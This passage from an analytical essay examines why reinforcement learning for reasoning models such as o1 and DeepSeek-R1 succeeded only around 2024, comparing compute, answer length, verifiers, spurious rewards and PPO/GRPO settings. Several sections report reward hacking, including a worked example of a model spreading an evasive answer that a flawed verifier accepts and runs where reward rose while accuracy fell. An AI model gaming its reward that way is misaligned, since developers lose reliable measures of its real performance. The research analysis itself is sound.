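The comparison between limits of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens is the closest thing here to a controlled test of the length explanation. The model with the lower limit improved faster at first, but the one with the higher limit overtook it as training continued, both on the held-back problems and on other tests. By fitting curves to the early part of each run, Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted that the higher limit would produce the better model.

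Increasing answer length and training compute together therefore improved results more than increasing each separately. A team that could afford only a short run would have been right to choose short answers, because long ones would have given worse results for the same money. But it could also have wrongly concluded that longer answers don't help in general. This may partly explain why earlier groups kept their length limits low, although none of the developers has said so.

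The test's lower limit, 14,000 tokens, is about 14 times the 1,024 tokens that Shao and colleagues allowed in early 2024. The test therefore doesn't measure the effect of raising the limit from 1,000 tokens to 14,000, which may have mattered more than raising it from 14,000 to 32,000. The model had also already gone through supervised fine-tuning and wrote its reasoning in a separate section from the start of the experiment. A similar comparison on a base model from 2022 or 2023, with limits from 1,000 tokens upwards, would give more direct evidence about the delay.

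### The first public success was cheap

DeepSeek's first successful runs were not very expensive, which suggests that the necessary compute was already within reach before 2024. According to the DeepSeek-AI Team, training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs a little over eight days, which comes to about $200,000 at the team's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
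| Creating examples for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total cost excludes salaries, pretraining, and earlier experiments on smaller models. If R1-Zero used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, then pretraining the base model took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5 million at the same price per GPU-hour.

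A similar run would have cost more in 2022, but large companies could have paid for it, so money is very unlikely to have been what stopped Google. Its Minerva model used all 540 billion parameters for every token, about 15 times as many as R1-Zero. At the same cost per operation, training Minerva on equally long answers would have cost about $3 million. The real figure might have been several times higher because the hardware of 2022 was less efficient, and Minerva might not have been able to handle such long answers at all.

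The compute explanation still holds in a weaker form: companies could have paid for a long training run but had no good reason to expect it to work. It also helps to explain why progress was so fast once they had such a reason. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to the cost of training o3, so the company gets ten times as much reinforcement learning for only about 9% more in total.

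That advantage disappears as reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the budget. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The first developers to find that the method worked could therefore keep multiplying its compute for more than a year before cost became a serious obstacle.

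## Experiments that vary the tasks and the reward

More training helps only as long as the reward still measures what the developers care about. According to the task explanation, using fixed programs to score the model's answers made longer training useful, because these programs are harder to exploit than a learned reward and so can remain reliable over thousands of training steps.

A flawed reward can look harmless at first. Suppose a verifier always accepts one kind of evasive answer, which the model gives once in 1,000 attempts, and the model's honest attempts are right 40% of the time. If each round of training keeps only the accepted answers, the odds of an evasive answer grow 2.5-fold per round. After three rounds, 1.5% of the answers are evasive, which a developer could easily miss, but after eight rounds, 60% are. Evasive answers spread more slowly when honest attempts succeed more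 often. At 90% honest accuracy, their odds would grow by only 11% per round.

### Rewards that went wrong

DeepSeek published an example in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Over about 700 training steps, the score from a learned reward model kept rising while the language model's pass@1 on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The plotted accuracies all lie between 28% and 36%, so the drop was at most eight points.

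However, this reward model scored helpfulness and wasn't designed to recognise correct programs. DeepSeek had trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that needed no reasoning, with DeepSeek-V3 choosing the better answer in each pair. The team had tried to remove obvious biases, for example by keeping the preferred answers about as long as the rejected ones. So the plot shows that training for one quality can damage another, even with some care. It doesn't show that a reward model trained to score correctness would fail in the same way, and DeepSeek published no comparable plot for such a model.

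The last stage of R1's reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team used preference rewards only in the final 400, because they had seen that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

Rahman and colleagues made a closer comparison by changing the reward while keeping the same training problems. When they rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers, prolonged training collapsed. When they rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer, the reward spiked and accuracy then dropped. Both substitute rewards failed only after a while, as the task explanation predicts.

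Rewards computed by a program can go wrong too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes small-budget runs with such rewards, including one where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploited a reward with several components, Verma responded by making the reward depend on a correct answer. A long run therefore needs a reward that is hard to earn without solving the problem, and having a program compute the reward does not guarantee that.

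### Easy to check, easy to train

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalizes this into the rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He reasons that anyone who can check solutions to a task can build a reinforcement learning environment for it. Preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, a programming site can write tests for an exercise in advance, and a list of famous Dutch footballers helps somewhat to check an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player". Karpathy similarly argues that what matters is how far an AI can practise a task.

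Wei's rule fits the uneven pattern of progress after o1. It is less useful for explaining why the change came in 2024, since answers to the MATH problems were just as easy to verify in 2021. The rule also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and competition mathematics may not have been possible for the models of 2021.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training one popular model with unreliable rewards still mostly worked, though it should have failed if reliable rewards were essential. (This group, based mainly at the University of Washington, is separate from the Shao and colleagues who wrote *DeepSeekMath*.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on competition problems collected by Agentica, changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

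| What earned the reward | Points gained on MATH-500 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Rewards assigned at random, with a 50% chance of reward, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The model still gained 15–20 points when the chance was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds.

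Unlike the Qwen models, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards, while spurious rewards left its performance unchanged or made it worse. Shao, Li and colleagues warned that many published methods had shown gains mainly on Qwen models, where almost any reward seems to work.

### Why random rewards can help

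The group traced much of the effect to code reasoning, its term for writing code while working through a problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the output 10.816653826391969, and correctly gave the exact answer as 3√13. Of its answers with code, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to about 96%.

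If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. Its actual contribution is uncertain because the model may have been choosing code for easier problems. But the group also raised the model's score by 15 points without any training, by making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the group rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the reward stopped helping.

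A random reward doesn't favour code, so something else must have pushed the model towards it. The fact that most rewarded answers were right can't explain the push, because most penalised answers were right too. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which in GRPO and PPO stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer.

Suppose the clipping limit is 20% of a token's current probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108% but can reach its lower limit of 72%, so clipping restricts only its decreases. Over many random rewards and penalties, its probability drifts upwards. A token with a probability of 5% can reach both of its limits, 4% and 6%, so it gets no such advantage. The model's existing habits therefore become more common whether or not they help, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B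 they did help.

When the group removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance. This mechanism probably contributed little to R1, because DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10 in that model's first stage of reinforcement learning, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the limit applies.

Correct rewards also made the model use more code at first, but it then used less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which did worse with code than without it, used code less when trained on correct rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found the same on logic puzzles, where random rewards and rewards for format did little to reduce the model's use of code. Unlike a random reward, which can only strengthen whichever habit the model already has, a useful reward can favor good habits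 over bad ones.

### Leaked problems or a badly chosen prompt?

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that was not in its training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

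The AIME results are consistent with some leakage of exam questions into the models' training data. On the 2024 exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, whose questions came after the training data, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Simple recall of answers can't fully explain the model's performance, though. Shao, Li and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems with new numbers, which also change the answers. But it stopped using code when a problem was retold with a different story. The model seems to have learned methods for handling problems that look like the ones in the test, but not a general skill.

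The prompt may also explain much of the gain. Liu and colleagues found that the same model, without any training, scored 69.0% when given only the question, so 300 steps of training with random rewards helped about as much as removing Qwen's official prompt. Training with correct rewards led to a score about 9 points higher than removing the prompt did, and that difference is a fairer estimate of how much the information in the reward contributed.

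Recent work supports this reading and extends it beyond Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo-2 on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. The model's accuracy on real mathematics problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps, provided the prompt asked it to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model can't learn mathematics from random tokens and coin tosses, so it must already have been able to solve many of these problems.

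Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* describes an objection that clipping bias is too small to act as a signal, so the strength of the starting model must matter more. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

These results don't show that a random reward could have produced o1 or R1. The gains came in a few hundred training steps, on tests where a better prompt could also raise scores, and they mostly vanished on a new exam. But they weaken a common argument for the task explanation, because when a model improves by 20 points after training with a verifier, little of that gain may come from the verifier. Measuring the verifier's contribution requires a comparison run with random rewards.

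### How much error can training tolerate?

Real verifiers make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and its errors are otherwise random. A correct answer then earns a − b more than a wrong one, on average. With a perfect verifier, the difference is 1. If the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6, so the average update points in the same direction but is 40% smaller, and learning is slower and noisier. If a equals b, the reward gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

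Errors that a model can learn to cause, as in the example of the evasive answer, are much more dangerous than random ones. A verifier that wrongly accepts 20% of answers at random is a nuisance, but one that always accepts a particular phrase might look nearly perfect when developers test it on ordinary answers, then fail completely once the model discovers the phrase.

Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen seemed to tolerate up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, though 50% did harm on graph puzzles. The wrong labels were the model's own most common mistakes, so at 70%, training rewarded a common mistake on most problems and the right answer on only a minority. It is hard to see how such labels could have taught the model mathematics. Qwen's existing habits probably explain much of the result, as they did with random rewards.

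A weak model may also be too limited to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit an error if it never produces the answer that triggers it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size. This complicates the task explanation, because the models of 2021 and 2022 would probably have been slower than those of 2024 to find the weaknesses of a learned reward. Reward hacking is therefore a less likely reason for the earlier models' modest results. It would have become a more serious obstacle as models improved, and developers began to switch to fixed rules during that period.

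### When another model does the judging

Many useful tasks have no single correct answer, so developers also use language models as judges. If these judges worked as well as exact checking, the case for fixed rules would be weaker. DeepSeek's model judge was reliable on short answers, but DeepSeek gave it the correct answers to compare them with.

*R-Align* (2026) examined judges that explain their verdict before choosing the better of two answers. They often chose correctly for unsound reasons. Across three benchmarks, the rate was 37–62% for RRM-32B and 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were sound, so the rates depend on its judgement. A judge that relies on superficial cues can be right about ordinary answers but wrong about answers from a model that has learned to include those cues. This could plausibly cause long training runs to fail,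 but the paper measured these rates on fixed answers, before any training against the judge.

Exact checking has a weakness too, because it ignores how the model reached the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle whose answers a program could score. To test whether the model used its chain of thought, they cut the chain off at successive points, forced an answer, and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If that probability hardly changes, the answer was effectively settled before the reasoning began.

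Training generally improved accuracy, but the written reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks. By the end of training, the reasoning mattered very little on 18 tasks. Where it was both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning became reliably more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

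A checkable problem therefore teaches reasoning only if the model can't easily solve it without reasoning. Small models can learn shortcuts for some puzzles, such as rearranging a grid of numbers, but a shortcut is less likely to work on a competition problem that needs several dependent steps. Yu and colleagues also found that a little supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning beforehand made the answer depend more on the later reasoning. Here too, the starting model affects what a reward can teach.

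### Problems of the right difficulty

Developers often keep only the problems a model solves sometimes, to avoid groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Suppose a model never solves 60% of the problems in a set, always solves 20%, and solves each of the remaining 20% about three times in ten. In a step with 32 problems and 16 answers to each, only about six problems would be useful. If the developers dropped the problems the model always or never solves, nearly all 32 would be useful, and the same computing power would provide about five times as much feedback.

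A list of problems chosen at the start goes out of date as the model improves. DAPO, a training recipe published in 2025, addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards uninformative groups during training and draws new questions until the batch is full. According to Verma, DAPO outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on the AIME in half as many steps. But DAPO also changed the clipping rule, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from choosing better problems.

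Besides saving computing power, filtering out problems the model never solves should remove many that have wrong answers in the answer key, because the model's answers often never match those keys. Overly hard problems can also harm training. Zeng and colleagues saw Mistral 7B's answers grow longer without improving when it was trained on such problems.

But developers didn't need a new invention to filter by difficulty, because the training loop already samples several answers to each question, and the results show which questions to drop. In the example above, a group that didn't filter in 2022 could also have compensated by training for about five times as many steps. Poor filtering could have made early runs disappointing, but it would not have stopped a company with enough computing power and a model that solved some of the problems.

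### What the problems of 2021 lacked

DeepSeek says that it took its mathematical training problems only from competitions held before 2023, so they all existed almost two years before o1. This is better evidence than the release date of MATH, because these problems were used in training that worked.

A shortage of problems also seems unlikely to explain the delay. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics. R1-Zero reportedly made 1.6 passes through its data, which would imply about 208,000 problems, so the list may be incomplete. Either total is of the same order of magnitude as the 144,000 questions used for *DeepSeekMath*. With a suitable model, training on even one problem can raise the benchmark score substantially. Shao, Li and colleagues measured a 26-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on a single example with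 the correct answer, though a better prompt could have produced most of that gain.

Verifier quality is a more plausible constraint outside mathematics. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their tests. It had its 2024 model DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs to generate tests, then kept only the tests that passed correct submissions and caught incorrect ones. A developer in 2021 would have needed people to do much of this work. The check for science questions was weaker because they were multiple-choice, with four to eight options each, so a random guess earned the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

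For mathematics, the remaining argument that the tasks explain the timing is about difficulty, which depends on the model as well as the problem. An olympiad problem from 2020 was useless for training a model that never solved it, but became useful once a better model solved it one time in ten. In that sense, the supply of suitable hard problems grew before 2024 because base models improved, even though the problems were old.

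## Experiments that vary the algorithm

By 2025, developers had dropped several components that reinforcement learning on reasoning had seemed to need. They replaced PPO's value network with a group average, and process rewards and tree search with a check of the final answer. If the old components had been hurting training, removing them could explain why the method began to work. Several groups have since compared the old and new algorithms directly.

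### From a second network to a group average

PPO and GRPO both work with advantages. A token's advantage measures how much better the answer turned out than expected, and training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely. PPO's second network, the value network, updates this expectation after each token, so every token can have its own advantage. GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same one:

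advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that GRPO saves a lot of memory but less time, because generating the answers remains the main bottleneck. If a value network took about as much compute as updating the model, it would add only 7–17% to the total at the ratios Lambert reports for Olmo 3. Switching to GRPO would therefore not have made an unaffordable run affordable for a group that already had enough memory for PPO.

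### A default that made PPO look bad

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ (lambda) setting was 0.95, the value used in most open-source versions, but nearly matched GRPO when λ was 1.0.

λ controls how far back in an answer the final reward reaches. Let δₜ be the change in the value network's prediction when the model adds token t. For the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the last prediction. If rewards count equally whenever they arrive, PPO calculates:

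advantage of token t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the actual reward minus the network's prediction just before token t. When λ is 0.95, each token between t and the end reduces the weight of the actual reward by 5%.

| Distance from the end of the answer | Weight of the actual reward, λ = 0.95 | Weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 1 |
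| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 |

With the default setting, the verifier's score therefore has almost no direct effect on the updates to the start of a long answer. Those updates depend instead on how the value network's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens. If the predictions are good, this works, and a lower λ makes the updates less noisy. But DeepSeek argues that good predictions are especially hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

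*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same problem. With λ at 1.0, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. With λ at 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable.

Two other common PPO settings can discourage long answers. One is the discount factor, γ (gamma), which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 at the end of a 500-token answer is worth 0.61 at the first token, while the same reward at the end of a 10,000-token answer is worth less than 0.0001. Hu and colleagues report that γ values below 1 shortened the answers and made it hard to improve the final performance.

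The other setting is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers used in RLHF. PPO usually applies this penalty at every token, so DeepSeek warns that it may implicitly penalize long answers. If it averaged 0.0005 per token, a 500-token answer would lose 0.25 and a 10,000-token answer would lose 5, five times the reward for being correct. Hu and colleagues got their best results without a drift penalty.

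A developer who reused PPO settings from robotics or chatbots could therefore have concluded that reinforcement learning can't teach long reasoning. The algorithm and length explanations would then describe the same obstacle, because those settings would have kept the answers short.

### Plain PPO matches DeepSeek's result

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B to 48.1% on the 2024 AIME with λ and γ both set to 1, no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a reward only for correct answers. DeepSeek had reached 47.0% from the same base model.

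Hu and colleagues stress that their PPO run needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. But each step used 64 answers to each of 128 questions, so their 1,200 or so steps took about 9.8 million answers. If DeepSeek used 512 answers per step, as it did for R1-Zero, its 10,000 steps took only about 5 million. The PPO run may therefore have needed more answers in total.

Hu and colleagues also used little of what makes PPO distinctive. They updated the language model only once per batch, instead of several times, so PPO's clipping had no effect. With λ also set to 1, their method was close to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, with a value network to estimate the expected reward. An old algorithm applied to a base model from 2024 was evidently enough to match DeepSeek's result.

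No algorithm consistently wins in more recent comparisons. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B learned Countdown about equally well with PPO and GRPO. After 250 steps, it scored 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO, on a measure weighted 90% for accuracy and 10% for correct formatting. Both runs were compared at the same number of steps rather than the same compute, which slightly favours PPO because each of its steps uses more compute.

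The algorithms ranked differently when used to train models that answer questions by searching for information. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that REINFORCE was the most accurate overall, and that GRPO runs often collapsed while PPO runs were stable. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that needed one step of research, but worse on those that needed several.

### From 30% to 50% on the AIME

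The details of a recipe can still matter a lot. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and got 30% on the 2024 AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek's result with the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report. They then made five changes, one after another, and reached 50%.

| Change, added to those above it | What it does | 2024 AIME |
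|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the token limit instead of penalizing them | 36% |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens become more common faster | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalizes answers increasingly as they near the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, however long its answer | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

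Most of these gains came from outside the update rule. The two changes to how overlong answers were treated added nine points, and better selection of questions added eight. Clip-higher and token-level loss, which change how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, added only three together. This division is rough, because each change might have helped more or less if the changes had been added in a different order. Yu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation 32 times but don't report repeating the training.

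Even the disappointing first run raised the base model's score from near zero to 30%, more than twice GPT-4o's. So this base model could improve a lot without any of the five changes.

### GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers

Token-level loss corrects a flaw in how GRPO handles length. GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a long answer has less effect than each token in a short one. In the example with eight answers, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. The penalty per token is 0.00058 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth of that for one of 10,000 tokens. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

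Among correct answers, this bias favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified the bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. *Learning When to Think* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO removes both the averaging over length and the division by the standard deviation.

Some of the growth in answer length during GRPO training may come from wrong answers that the algorithm penalizes too weakly, so longer answers are not always a sign of better reasoning. To find the source of the growth, researchers need to track the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

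### How few additions are enough?

By mid-2025, researchers had proposed many such corrections, and some contradicted each other. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, another method uses the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO does not divide at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested common techniques separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. (This group, led from Alibaba, is not the one that proposed Dr. GRPO.)

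Many of the techniques helped in one setting and not in another. Token-level loss improved base models, but post-trained models usually did better without it. Clip-higher helped post-trained models but had little benefit for base models or even harmed them somewhat, although Yu, Zhang and colleagues had seen a small gain on one base model. Ignoring cut-off answers helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but made much less difference at 20,000.

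Dividing by the standard deviation made the updates too large on easy problems, because the standard deviation became very small once nearly all the answers were correct. On harder problems, dividing by it hardly mattered.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined token-level loss and a standard deviation computed over the whole batch with PPO's clipping, without using a value network. They report that this combination beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on average across six mathematics tests.

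*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler recipe. It added only clip-higher to GRPO's default settings and kept everything fixed for 4,380 steps. This raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on nine mathematics tests from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and went through nine training stages with changing settings, reached 53.1%.

He et al. estimate that their run used half as much compute as ProRL-V2. But they calculated this from the maximum answer length, and their model's answers settled at 4,000–5,000 tokens when the limit was 15,000, so the true ratio could be quite different.

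*JustRL* also tested two standard techniques, and both made the results worse. A penalty on overlong answers lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 55% to 50%, and a more lenient verifier lowered it further, to 45%. The same kind of penalty had come with a three-point gain in *DAPO*. In *JustRL*, answers became much less varied with the penalty, so the model may have settled on short solutions before trying enough alternatives.

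This is good evidence that many of the additions are unnecessary for improving an existing reasoning model. It is weaker evidence that they were unnecessary in 2024, because the starting model had already learned long reasoning by imitating R1. A recipe that improves such a model might not have been enough to create the first reasoning model.

### How much of a gain is noise?

Many of the differences between algorithms are only a few points. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model had a 40% chance of solving each question, its score on a single attempt at the exam would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging 32 attempts would reduce that to about 1.6.

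By this estimate, the one-point rise from token-level loss in *DAPO* and the 1.1-point lead of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* over DeepSeek could easily be evaluation noise. The 20-point rise across all five changes is too large to be explained that way. Training runs also vary, and averaging many answers from one trained model does not reduce that variation.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured several sources of noise in models' scores. Changing only the random seed, which determines the sampled tokens, produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The same model's scores also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters and by up to 15 points with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

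They then tested published models under the same conditions. Most models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the small R1-distilled model showed no significant improvement over it. Agentica's DeepScaleR was an exception. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the starting model, though Agentica had reported 43%.

Gains from reinforcement learning on base models held up better. The table shows the results for models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

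| Model | MATH-500 | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 77.1% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, trained with GRPO | 77.9% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with PPO | 83.9% | 19.7% | 15.7% |

The model trained with PPO, the older algorithm, did best on all three tests. But Hu and colleagues also had about 16 times as many training problems as the SimpleRL-Zoo group, so the result doesn't show that PPO is the better algorithm. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as they increased the number of problems from 7,500 to 57,000. The choice between PPO and GRPO may well have mattered less than the training problems.

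### Software for long runs

The algorithm specifies how rewards change the model, while the training software affects how quickly and reliably a run proceeds. Long answers make the software much more important. Suppose a batch has 512 answers with an average length of 4,000 tokens, and the longest has 32,000. If the software pads every answer to that length, it processes 16.4 million positions for only 2 million real tokens. DeepSeek's system avoids most of this waste by sorting answers by length and packing several into each block. Training on short answers of similar length would have required much less of this engineering.

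Good public software for these runs was also fairly new. DeepSeek generated answers with vLLM, which its developers described in 2023. Hu and colleagues built on OpenRLHF. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used verl, as did He and colleagues. The papers on OpenRLHF and verl date from 2024. Software therefore fits the timing better than the algorithms do, at least for groups that relied on public tools, though OpenAI could have built its own earlier.

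Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that small differences in the data or settings could grow during training into large differences in the result. A group that saw poor results in 2022 would therefore have had trouble telling whether the cause was the base model, a bad setting or a bug.

### Did bad settings delay the first success?

GRPO's simplicity helps explain why it spread so fast after R1. A newcomer could get it working without training a value network or knowing that the usual λ was wrong. But GRPO was convenient, not necessary, since Open-Reasoner-Zero worked without it.

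The first success is much harder to explain this way. Shao and colleagues already used GRPO in early 2024, so λ played no part in their modest gains. OpenAI is also unlikely to have missed a mistake about λ for years, because John Schulman, PPO's first author, worked there and had led the 2015 paper that introduced the method of calculating advantages that uses λ.

Bad defaults are a more plausible cause of failures at groups with less experience of reinforcement learning. The λ experiments show that a common setting can badly hurt training even on a modern model, but they don't show that it caused any particular early group to fail. Researchers could test this by repeating an early PPO experiment with its original model and problems, changing only λ, the discount factor and the drift penalty. A large improvement would mean that at least part of the delay was avoidable with the models of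 the time.

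## What each explanation implies for predicting sudden jumps

Someone trying to predict o1 in mid-2024 would have watched base models, prices, training budgets, verifiers or algorithms, depending on which explanation they believed. Whether any of these could have provided a useful warning depends partly on how sudden the improvement was, which varies a lot with how it is measured.

### How sudden the jump was

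A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because the best models reach top scores within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but at first released only a preview and a smaller version, o1-mini. The scores below come from the data Epoch AI used in September 2026.

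| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |

Simple extrapolation would have missed this. A straight line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 3 points a year and reaches 130.7 on the day o1-mini came out. A forecaster who noticed that progress had picked up, and used only the months from Claude 3 Opus onwards, would have expected 132.6. By mid-December the same two lines reach 131.5 and 135.6, at least 7 points below o1. (Epoch AI calculated these scores later, so nobody had exactly these numbers at the time.)

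However, the first reasoning models scored in or near the normal range. Epoch AI fitted a line to the leading ordinary models, and the line's 90% prediction interval for September 2024 ran from about 127 to 138, which includes both o1-preview and o1-mini. Only the full o1 was clearly above the interval, and R1 was almost exactly at its upper edge. The line uses models released up to February 2025, so it describes what was unusual in hindsight. Still, someone following only this index might reasonably have waited until December to conclude that the trend had changed.

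Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change earlier, on 8 April 2024, five months before o1, with the rate rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If progress jumped suddenly, this method would date the change too early, because it fits two straight lines that have to meet and can represent a jump only as an earlier bend. The separate lines that Epoch AI later fitted to ordinary and reasoning models show this effect. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. The 90% interval for the bend is also wide, from March 2023 to August 2024.

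Some of the earlier acceleration may be real. The best score rose 3.5 points between February and June 2024, after hardly moving for a year, and the four models responsible were all ordinary. This would fit the base-model explanation, though four models in four months are weak evidence. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

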